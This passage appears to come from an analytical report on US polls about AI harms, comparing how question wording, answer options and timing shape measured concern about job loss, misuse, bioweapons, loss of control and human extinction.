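Job loss ranked first in every state in Anthropic's survey, but only among the 20 harms that Anthropic listed. A list can't measure concern about something that isn't on it, as in Martin's example of a list of national problems that omitted the energy shortage.

The four harms that Verasight reports don't include environmental damage, which many Americans worry about. EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, describes a 2025 poll in *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats*. In that poll, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 41% were at least very concerned. If people had answered the same way in Verasight's survey, environmental damage would have ranked above relationships with AI.

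Hacking can replace job loss as the top concern. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 73% of the 2,545 US adults in the October Ipsos poll saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems, while 65% feared significant job losses. Authoritarian control, which like hacking is missing from Verasight's reported items, was among the top three of 16 harms in a study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research on psychology and decision-making.

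### Misuse and loss of control

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked US adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about harm by autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Of those polled, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

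The sample was 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a report by the Turkish state news agency. Quinnipiac's usual method is to have live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers and speak English or Spanish, as the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) explains for a survey of 963 registered voters in July. The margin of error in July was 4.1 points, about 1.3 times what the simple formula gives. If the same factor applies in September, the margin for the gap between the two answers is

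$$1.3\times 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52+0.33-(0.52-0.33)^2}{1202}}\approx 0.07$$

or about seven points. The lead for misuse is 19 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the poll that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The question can't show that, because it measures how many people lean each way but not how strongly. Someone who fears both dangers, but fears criminals slightly more, gives the same answer as someone who thinks rogue AI is nonsense. People who fear both seem to be common. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so at least 40% of adults had this concern and still didn't choose autonomous agents.

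Worry about loss of control appears more common when pollsters ask about it separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although this wasn't the most widespread fear in the poll. This result is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33%, because people who worry about loss of control may worry more about something else.

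The CBS result is harder to reconcile with the 27% who worried about rogue AI in Anthropic's survey. Severity may explain part of the gap. The Decoder describes Anthropic's item as a rogue AI that destroys civilisation, while CBS mentioned only harm to people, which could be as limited as an AI agent wiping a hospital's records. Anthropic's flagging step would also have lowered its figure. The CBS poll also came later, in a month when Quinnipiac noted "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The published results can't show how much each factor contributed.

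Loss of control gets its highest ratings when the question is about what the government should do. In an October poll reported by the Associated Press (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so the harms that came first and last on Anthropic's list rated about equally here. But people can want the government to guard against a harm without expecting it to happen, and hardly anyone would say that AI should escape human control.

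More people worried about misuse than about loss of control both in Quinnipiac's forced choice and in Anthropic's list of separate harms. Anthropic found that criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than rogue AI did. This makes it less likely that people chose misuse in Quinnipiac's question only because it is the broader category. Familiarity may be a better explanation. Anthropic points out that the most common fears all have a precedent in an earlier technology, and most people have already received a scam call or read about a data breach.

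Some cases fit both categories. If a criminal sends an AI agent to break into one bank and it then attacks others without being told to, a human has used AI to do harm and an autonomous agent has also done harm. Quinnipiac reports no "both" option, so a respondent who pictured such a case had to decide who deserved more blame.

### Bioweapons

Good data on public concern about AI-assisted bioweapons are scarce. The clearest recent survey question comes from the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) by Demand Progress, an advocacy group. The polling firm Bullfinch Group ran the survey online in September 2025. The survey asked 2,000 adults whether they believed that AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years, and gave "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users" as examples. Of these adults,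 63% answered yes, 17% answered no and 20% were unsure.

Because the item lists blackmail alongside weapons, people who think a swindler could use AI to extort money should answer yes even if they consider an AI-designed virus impossible, so the 63% doesn't measure fear of bioweapons. Weapons and blackmail are only examples, so people could also answer yes with some other danger in mind. The word "could" makes the statement easy to agree with, since almost any technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The item also measures what people believe, not how worried they are.

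The share of unsure answers is more informative, but it isn't unusual for this survey. On the other three AI questions that Demand Progress published, between 12% and 23% of respondents were unsure. People therefore seem about as uncertain about dangerous uses of AI as about AI policy.

Demand Progress also mentioned these weapons in a question about legal liability. Given two options, 59% chose the one saying that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold the companies liable. The other, chosen by 20%, said that Congress should protect companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". The remaining 21% were unsure. Only the pro-industry option included a frightening example, which surely reduced its support, so the result is weak evidence of opinion on either bioweapons or liability.

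Anthropic's item on terrorism comes closest to a separate rating of worry about AI-made bioweapons. It ranked above rogue AI but outside the top three, so the share who worried about it must lie between 27% and 50%. Terrorists could also use AI in many other ways, so this range gives only a loose upper limit on worry about terrorists using it to make bioweapons.

People seldom bring up bioweapons themselves. In Pew's 2025 survey, about 6% of all adults rated the risks of AI high and mentioned criminals or other bad actors when they explained why. Even if all those replies had been about bioweapons, the share would be about a tenth of Demand Progress's 63%, and the true figure must be far lower, because Pew's examples for the category include scams and hacking. YouGov found something similar when it had an AI interviewer talk to Americans about AI. Misuse was the most emotionally charged topic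 in those conversations, but YouGov summarized it broadly as violence, criminal activity and "other security threats".

Experts who worry about AI and biology tend to have specific dangers in mind, such as a model that helps someone with little training make a pathogen. None of these survey items describes such a danger, so the results can't show whether the public worries about it more or less than experts do.

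### Does naming a harm reveal a worry or create one?

The best reason to think that naming a harm reveals a worry people already had is that they recognise much more than they can recall. Someone asked an open-ended question about the dangers in their home might forget carbon monoxide, even though they bought a detector for it last year, but they would report the concern if the question named it.

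The results give some support to the view that mentioning a harm isn't enough to make people worry about it. If it were, roughly the same share of people would worry about each harm on a list. Anthropic's figures range from 27% to 64%, and for 17 of the 20 harms, most people said they weren't worried. People also don't endorse everything a pollster mentions. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of hacking, but only a third thought AI would simplify everyday tasks.

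The opposing argument is that by asking about a harm, a pollster implies that it is worth taking seriously, so someone who has never thought about it can easily express concern. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) seems to show this effect. In it, 64% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and 66% agreed that it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". Many respondents probably had no settled view on either point before the survey and agreed with any statement that sounded plausible, whether it was alarming or hopeful.

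These were agree-disagree items, which are especially prone to acquiescence, so the effect may be smaller on a rating scale, though it is unlikely to vanish. In Verasight's survey, 82% of respondents expressed some concern about job loss, and the only other options were "not at all" and not knowing the topic. With Anthropic's extra step, the figure was 64%. Some of that difference may come from people who had no worry worth mentioning until Verasight asked.

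Job loss ranks first in every state, but this doesn't prove that the worry is real. Anthropic gave everyone the same questions, so any effect of the wording would show up in every state too.

A third possibility is that people rate a particular harm according to their general feeling about AI. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. For cognitive dependency, the figures were 46% and 62%. The gap is 16 points for both harms, although they have little in common. If a general feeling explains both answers, naming a harm doesn't reveal or create a specific worry.

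The evidence that people already worry about a harm is strongest for job loss. Some people mention it unprompted, most expect it to happen, and it comes first on the longest list. The evidence is weakest for bioweapons, which people rarely mention and which the clearest recent survey question combines with other dangers. Some of Demand Progress's respondents may have first heard of the danger in the question itself. Their concern could still be sincere, and even well founded, but it would be a reaction to new information and might fade within a week. Verasight's "unfamiliar" option would help identify these people, whereas "unsure" groups them with people who know the subject but can't decide.

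## How many people fear that AI could end humanity?

Polls on human extinction are easier to find than polls on bioweapons, but their results range from 4% to 73%. The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, in which 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The lowest figure comes from a 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which estimated that 4% of US adults thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% thought nuclear war was.

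Several other polls fall in between. For the news outlet Politico, the London firm Public First asked Americans how large the risk is, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. YouGov (2026) asked how concerned people are, as it has since 2023. Jain describes a poll by the magazine The Argument on whether extinction is likely. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, asked people to name likely causes of extinction in their own words.

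| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How big is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | Do you agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority? | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
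| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | How likely is AI to end the human race? | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
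| YouGov (2025), August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of these are "most likely to cause human extinction"? (up to three) | 16% chose AI or robots |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | US and Dutch respondents | Name three likely causes of human extinction (open-ended) | About 7% (US) and 11% (Dutch) named AI |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Which one cause of extinction is the likeliest? | 4% AI |

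The questions differ most in whether people were asked about a feeling, a probability, a priority or a ranking. Changes in opinion over time explain little of this range, since Rethink Priorities got both 59% and 4% from US adults in the same year.

### Why a small chance can cause great concern

Concern reflects how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is, so even a small chance of extinction can justify a lot of concern. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today works out, on average, at about 82 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. Someone can therefore be very concerned about extinction and still be 99% sure that it won't happen.

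People can also think an outcome is likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers don't dread such an end, or see no point in worrying about something nobody can prevent. For AI, the two figures were almost equal, at 44% and 46%, though the same people didn't necessarily give both answers.

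People can also say yes to Quinnipiac's question without believing that extinction is likely. "Could" and "potentially" both allow for a remote possibility, a threat to survival may never be carried out, and the question covers any future AI system, however distant. YouGov's question describes a much more definite event, that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. But it asks about concern over that possibility, so a person can say yes without expecting it to happen.

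The two polls are 28 points apart, and part of that gap comes from people without an opinion. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18% chose it, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Leaving these people out of both polls gives

$$\frac{73}{73+25}\approx 74\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{45}{45+38}\approx 54\%$$

so the gap shrinks to 20 points. If the unsure people would have divided like everyone else, the "not sure" option accounts for about eight of the 28 points.

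Most of the extra concern in Quinnipiac's poll is in the stronger category. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned, compared with YouGov's 18%, while the "somewhat concerned" groups differ by only eight points. If softer wording had only brought in people with mild worries, most of the increase should have been in the "somewhat" group. Answers seem to have moved up along the whole scale, perhaps because of the wording or perhaps because people were more worried by September.

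There is some reason to think people had become more worried. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and about half of the people in Public First's poll thought that AI leaders who give such warnings sincerely believe them, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. However, when Quinnipiac asked about everyday life, the share expecting more harm than good was 53% in September, compared with 55% in March. That limits how much of the gap a general rise in pessimism can explain, but news about rogue AI could easily affect answers about survival without changing answers about daily life.

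### The trend since 2023

YouGov's poll series is the best measure of change over time because its wording has stayed nearly the same. It began with a poll of 20,810 US adults in April 2023.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned (%) | Somewhat concerned (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18 | 25 | 43 |
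| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | Not given | Not given | 36 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18 | 27 | 45 |

The first row comes from YouGov (2023), the third from YouGov, and the 2024 total from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary on a marketing website. Concern in the spring of 2026 was almost exactly the same as three years earlier. The share who were very concerned hardly changed in any of the polls that report it.

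The low figure for 2024 is probably not just bad luck in sampling. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for its 2026 survey. If the margin in 2024 was about the same, the margin for the difference between the two would be

$$\sqrt{3.8^2+3.8^2}\approx 5.4$$

and the actual difference is nine points. People may have become calmer as chatbots grew familiar and then more worried again. The questions that came earlier in each survey could also matter. In 2026, YouGov asked about extinction after it had asked about up to ten other possible results of AI, such as deepfakes, the loss of privacy and the creation of harmful weapons.

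The total may have risen since then. A later YouGov article, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives has barely changed.

At the start of the series, YouGov tested whether earlier questions in a poll affected people's answers about extinction. Before the extinction question, its first poll had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then about a pause in AI development, in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics said that this could push people towards concern. A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll that dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the one about extinction. It also asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI alongside eight other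 possible causes, and let people say that extinction through AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

This is reassuring, but YouGov made all the changes at once, so some may have cancelled others out. For example, removing the words "profound risks" should lower concern, while opening with a series of questions about the end of the human race could easily raise it. To separate the effects, YouGov would have needed a split ballot that changed one feature at a time.

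In the second poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By contrast, when Annenberg asked about AI's overall impact in 2026, frequent users were much less negative than non-users. Age may explain some of YouGov's result. Concern was twice as common among adults under 30 (60%) as among those aged 65 and over (30%), and younger people probably used AI more. But young adults were also more concerned than older adults about asteroids and alien invasions, so their answers can't reflect only their views on AI.

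### When the question supplies the cause

Before YouGov's second poll named any cause of extinction, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone who has the second concern should logically have the first, because an end brought about by nuclear weapons is still an end. At least

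$$66-43=23$$

people in every hundred therefore gave answers that don't fit together.

YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a broader one that includes it. Alternatively, concern may have been greater when the question supplied a cause because a cause gives people something to picture. "The end of the human race" is abstract, but people have seen nuclear war in films and read about it in the news.

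For AI, the difference was only three points (46% compared with 43%), too small to mean much in a sample of 1,000. Another YouGov survey suggests the same pattern. It asked Americans about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI in 2026. It is lower, but the gap is again small and the figures come from separate surveys.

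In April 2023, 25% of Americans were concerned that an alien invasion could end humanity, compared with 46% for AI. Probably few of them were seriously worried about aliens, so a rating scale evidently produces quite a lot of concern about almost any catastrophe that a pollster lists. One person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes in the survey. Subtracting 25 points from the 46% for AI wouldn't necessarily give the share who were seriously worried about it, because people who take AI seriously may also be the ones who take aliens seriously. But the figure for AI was unexceptional among the nine causes. It ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

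### Does being concerned mean believing there is a risk?

In an article for Our World in Data, Roser describes the 73% whom Quinnipiac found to be concerned as people who "believe there is a risk". This is a small step if "a risk" means any chance above zero, since it would be strange to worry about something one considered impossible. In April 2023, only 10% of Americans told YouGov that AI could not possibly end the human race, so as many as 90% either thought it possible or weren't sure. As an estimate of how many people see any risk at all, 73% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

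Most readers, though, will take this to mean that people see a sizeable risk. Public First's poll is better evidence for that claim because it asked how large the risk was. According to The Express Tribune, 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total, 63%, is ten points below Quinnipiac's figure. If the two polls measured the same public, at least one adult in ten was concerned about AI threatening human survival but did not rate the risk of destruction as moderate or higher.

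That is still a majority, and it comes from a question about risk itself. But it is hard to know how literally to take the answers. Someone almost certain that AI would destroy humanity would have good reason to change their plans, and it seems unlikely that one American in six has done so. Some may have used the top of the scale to express alarm. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit, and many people would expect humanity to end somehow over a long enough period.

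The inconsistent answers about nuclear war indicate that at least some people who express concern about a particular cause form that concern while answering. "Believe" may not describe them accurately, because it suggests an opinion they held before the interview. Quinnipiac's result supports the claim that 73% of Americans take the idea seriously enough to call it concerning when asked, but it can't show how many already had an opinion about it.

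### How likely, and by when?

Fewer people say yes when the question is about likelihood. Jain reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The figure in YouGov's 2023 poll was 44%, but that includes everyone who said "somewhat likely", a phrase that some people might use for a chance of one in five. YouGov also polled adult citizens rather than registered voters. The difference between the two polls is therefore not enough to show that fear of extinction fell by 17 points, and YouGov's own series shows no such fall in concern.

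The time frame in the question also makes a large difference. From its poll of 2,444 adults, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. For extinction from any cause, YouGov found that 18% thought it at least somewhat likely in the next decade and 51% in the next thousand years. If a question gives no time frame, each person has to choose one, so two people who agree about the next 50 years can give different answers because one is considering a longer period.

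YouGov (2026) has also tried a wording that leaves out both concern and degrees of likelihood. In September 2026, it asked people in Britain whether AI "ending all human life" was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This separates the size of a danger from the feeling it causes, but "realistic" is ambiguous. A person who puts the chance at 5% might call the prospect realistic because it could happen, or unrealistic because it probably won't. The British question also isn't directly comparable to the American one, since someone can find a prospect realistic without being concerned about it.

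### Choosing the likeliest cause

Questions that make people choose between causes give the lowest figures, because they measure how AI ranks against other dangers. For example, someone might put the chance of extinction at 2% from AI, 3% from a pandemic and 5% from nuclear war. This person might well tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about AI, and would have good reason to agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But they would tell The Argument that extinction from AI is unlikely. They would choose AI as one of the three causes YouGov let people pick from its list, but would choose nuclear war when Rethink Priorities allowed only one. They would therefore count as worried about AI in some of the results and not in others, even though their opinion hadn't changed.

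In YouGov (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% a meteor or asteroid and 16% "robots / artificial intelligence". AI came fifth, as it had in the ratings of concern two years earlier. Alien invasion fell from 25% in those ratings to 2% here, which suggests that asking people to choose among causes excludes a lot of weak concern.

Lack of room on the ballot doesn't fully explain AI's low figure. The shares for all the listed causes, together with "other", add up to 208%, and 10% of people said they didn't know. If the remaining 90 people in every hundred had each used all three choices, they would have made 270 selections. They left

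$$3\times 90-208=62$$

unused. Nobody who chose something can have left more than two choices unused, so at least 31 people in every hundred had room for another cause. At most 16 of them can have chosen AI, which means that at least 15 in every hundred could have added it at no cost and didn't. These people may still have thought that AI posed some risk, but apparently not enough to belong on a list of the most likely causes.

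Rethink Priorities' 4% is lower mostly because people could choose only one cause. Careless answers also matter more for a figure this small. On YouGov's list, 3% chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives a rough idea of how many people answer such questions jokingly or at random.

The Existential Risk Observatory asked an open-ended question, so the results reflect which causes came to mind as well as how people ranked them. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI among their three causes. The American figure is less than half of YouGov's 16%, although both surveys allowed three causes. Part of the difference could be due to the two years between the surveys, but some of it is probably because people recognise an answer on a list more easily than they recall one. The 7% is therefore a better estimate of how many Americans already connected AI with extinction in 2023 than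 of how many would find the connection plausible.

### The statement on extinction risk

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that many leading AI researchers and company heads signed. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". When Rethink Priorities surveyed US adults about the statement, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

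This is an agree-disagree item, so acquiescence probably raised agreement. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have raised it further, since hardly anyone wants governments to ignore those. More importantly, the statement is about what the world should do, and people can want precautions against something they don't expect to happen. In Rethink Priorities' other 2023 poll, only 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. If the two samples represent the same public, at least 37% of adults agreed with the statement without thinking extinction even moderately likely in that time.

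Disagreement is just as ambiguous. Many of the people who rejected the statement said that other problems, such as climate change, deserved priority. Others didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of them saw different dangers in it. Someone in the first group might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still think other problems are more urgent, so we can't assume that all of the 26% of Americans who disagreed dismiss the risk.

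### Comparing the public with AI researchers

In a 2026 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, as their greatest worry about AI. This figure can't be compared directly with Quinnipiac's 73%, because the researchers could name only one worry, while Quinnipiac's respondents could be concerned about survival and other things too. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction, but worries more about disinformation that is already spreading, would not be among the 3%.

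Rethink Priorities' 4% is not a closer match for the researchers' 3%, because its question compared AI with other causes of extinction, not with other harms from AI. The nearest public equivalent is probably in the Civiqs survey, where 8% of those who named a danger mainly feared that AI would become autonomous. Some of them may not have had extinction in mind, so the true equivalent may be lower than 8%. On this measure, the public and the researchers are at most a few points apart. The measure doesn't show how probable either group thinks extinction is, and a fair comparison of their fears would require asking both the same question.

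## Is there one general worry about AI or many separate ones?

People who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about the others too. This is the best argument for keeping general questions about AI, even though their results differ so much that a pollster might reasonably want to ask only about named harms. If the tendency is strong, a single question can show who is more worried than whom, and respondents don't have to answer questions about twenty separate harms. A general question also lets respondents take into account harms the pollster never thought of, such as a data centre using up the local water supply.

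The Clearer Thinking study tests whether people who worry about one AI harm also tend to worry about others. The organisation recruited 403 people in the United States through its online platform, Positly, in October 2025 (Travis M., *Study Report*). Participants first rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Then they rated their concern about 16 possible harms, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

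| Rank | Harms, from most to least worrying |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Misinformation; scams and manipulation; authoritarian control |
| 4–9 | Job loss; concentration of power; autonomous weapons; ceding control to AI; ideological bias; plagiarism |
| 10–15 | Discrimination; inequality; people secretly using AI; superintelligence; low-quality AI content; relationships with AI |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems themselves |

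Of the 13 harms below the top three, only job loss is close enough to the top three that its rank relative to them is uncertain. AI suffering is clearly last, and the harms in between are close together. For example, superintelligence ranked just below people passing off AI's work as their own, but another sample could easily reverse that order.

Average concern was above 2 ("somewhat concerned") for every harm except AI suffering. When Travis M. averaged each person's 16 answers, 75% of participants had an average above 2, and the median average was 2.63.

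In the two opening questions, 55% of participants chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society and 21% chose one of the two lowest. For their own lives, the figures were 35% and 36%. But the two answers were closely connected. About 54% of participants gave the same rating to both, 43% were more concerned about society, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. So a general question can rank people's concern in roughly the same order whether it asks about society or about themselves, but produce very different headline figures.

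### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between answers and looks for hidden scores that could explain them. School marks are a familiar case. Pupils who do well in algebra usually do well in geometry, and a single score for mathematical ability can account for much of that pattern. With one hidden score, person $i$'s concern about harm $j$ is

$$x_{ij}=a_j\,g_i+e_{ij}$$

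where $g_i$ is the person's general worry about AI and $a_j$ is how strongly concern about this harm depends on it. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is everything else, which includes both a specific worry about the harm and random error.

The next step is to ask how much of the variance, a measure of how much people's answers differ, the hidden score can explain. Suppose that each of the 16 harms contributes one unit of variance. If the harms were unrelated, the best single score could explain only one unit out of 16, or about 6%. If everyone gave the same rating to all 16, it could explain everything. Travis M. found an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of harms, and every correlation was positive. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first factor's share would be

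$$\frac{1+15\times 0.48}{16}=\frac{8.2}{16}\approx 51\%$$

because the score picks up a harm's own unit and another 0.48 for each of the 15 harms related to it. Travis M. reports a dominant factor with about 50% of the variance. The report presents this as a second test alongside the correlations, but the calculation shows that it is nearly the same result in another form.

A first factor of this size doesn't rule out separate groups of worries either. Imagine two groups of eight harms, with a correlation of 0.66 inside each group and 0.32 between them. The average is still about 0.48, and the first factor still takes 51%. The difference appears in the second factor, which would take

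$$\frac{1+7\times 0.66-8\times 0.32}{16}\approx 19\%$$

compared with about 3% if all the harms were equally related. Travis M. found that the first factor was far larger than any other, which counts against a sharp division, though a milder one could still exist.

Other research suggests that the strength of the connection isn't peculiar to this sample. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, combined eight concerns into one scale. They included an AI robot recommending cancer treatment and AI-generated phone calls that trick people into giving away credit card details. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how well a set of items hangs together, but it rises with the number of items, so the average correlation is easier to compare. For eight items it works out at roughly

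$$\frac{0.87}{8-7\times 0.87}\approx 0.46$$

which is very close to Clearer Thinking's 0.48.

### Is half a lot?

With a correlation of 0.48, a person's concern can still differ considerably from one harm to another. Concern about job loss, for example, explains only about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in concern about autonomous weapons. Even the best overall score leaves about half of the variation in the 16 answers unexplained.

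A defender of general questions can reply that much of that other half is noise. In Annenberg's repeated survey, people's two answers to the same general question had a correlation of only 0.64. If ratings of particular harms are no more stable, ratings of two different harms could hardly have a correlation above 0.64, even if everyone had just one general worry. The correlation of 0.48 would then be three quarters of the maximum, and specific worries would account for only a modest part of people's consistent views.

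This is a generous estimate. Clearer Thinking's participants rated all the harms within minutes of one another, while Annenberg's had four months to change their minds. Mood on the day would have raised the correlations in Clearer Thinking's survey and lowered the one in Annenberg's.

The factor analysis also supports averaging people's answers to the 16 questions, whereas most polls rely on a single general question. Averaging cancels out much of the noise that affects any single answer. A direct test of the general question would be how closely people's opening rating of AI's effects on society matched the average of their 16 later ratings. Clearer Thinking collected both, but Travis M. doesn't report the correlation.

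### Other explanations for a single factor

A single factor can appear even when people have no general worry about AI. Acquiescence would produce one by raising the same people's ratings of every harm. A habit of using the top or middle of a scale would do the same, since all 16 items had the same answer options and a higher number always meant more concern. Even a few people who clicked the same option throughout to finish quickly would raise the correlations between items.

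If habits like these accounted for 15% of the variance in each answer, they would add 0.15 to every correlation, so harms with a true correlation of 0.33 would appear to correlate at 0.48. The factor analysis would give the same result as before and would not reveal the effect of these habits.

The low ratings for AI suffering show that many participants were reading the questions, but a tendency to agree could still have contributed to the correlations between harms. If everyone rated AI suffering one point lower, its average would fall but its correlations with the other harms would stay the same. Including some reassuring statements would be a better check, because a person with a real worry about AI should reject them, while someone who tends to agree would accept them along with the alarming ones.

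Another check is to ask the same people about dangers unrelated to AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) did this in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, using a Pew Research Center probability sample of 5,255 US adults. They applied latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, to nine items about AI's risks. They named the four resulting groups Extreme Alarm (29%), Concerned Pragmatists (43%), Moderate Skeptics (18%) and AI Ambivalent (11%).

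They then compared the groups' views on local road safety. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered hazards such as speeding, drunk driving and drivers distracted by their phones. The one exception was a question comparing AI with human drivers, where trust in AI mattered more than concern about it.

Rafe and colleagues explain the pattern with the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people judge many dangers through the same worldview. A tendency to be anxious, or to call any problem serious when a survey asks about it, could produce the same pattern. On any of these accounts, part of the general worry that surveys measure isn't specifically about AI. The worry is still real, but a pollster who wants to know what AI has added to people's worries would need to measure their other worries too.

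### Did more detail make people more worried?

Clearer Thinking randomly assigned 200 participants to see a one-sentence definition of each harm and the other 203 to see the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who saw the longer descriptions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference.

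The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. A quarter of participants had an average score of 2 or less and the median was 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is then

$$0.14\pm 1.96\times 0.9\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{203}}\approx 0.14\pm 0.18$$

or anything from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.32. The upper end is not trivial. It is what would happen if nearly one person in three moved up a full step on every harm.

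If longer descriptions really raise concern by 0.14 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. Clearer Thinking would have needed about 650 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The result does make a large effect unlikely, such as an average rise of half a point.

The texts also limit what the experiment can show. Even the short definitions were fairly alarming, and the one for autonomous weapons warned of "large-scale, unchecked lethal force". Participants who saw only these definitions were therefore not answering a neutral question.

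Some of the longer descriptions were partly reassuring. The one on discrimination added that humans are often biased too, and that their biases may be harder to fix than AI's. The one on AI suffering began by saying that, as far as we know, AIs aren't conscious. But the description of superintelligence ended with the possible extinction of all life on Earth. If concern about superintelligence rose and concern about discrimination fell, the two changes could cancel out in an average across all 16 harms.

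Clearer Thinking also repeated its two general questions at the end, to see whether rating so many harms had made people more worried about AI overall. The result would help show whether naming harms creates concern or only reveals it, but neither the full report nor Travis M.'s shorter account, *What's scaring people about AI?*, includes it. The full report's section on whether the study made people more concerned covers only the comparison between short and long descriptions. Both groups rated all 16 harms, so that comparison can't show whether rating them changed people's overall concern.

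### Party differences depend on the question

The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from almost nothing to 24 points, depending on which question about AI a pollster asks. If people had one general worry about AI and little else, the gap should be about the same on every question. The table gives percentages of each group, and the rows on AI ending humanity compare liberals with conservatives.

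| Question | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, June 2025) | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, 2023) | 42 | 45 | −3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, latest) | 61 | 44 | 17 |
| Concerned about a technology ending the human race (YouGov) | 46 | 37 | 9 |
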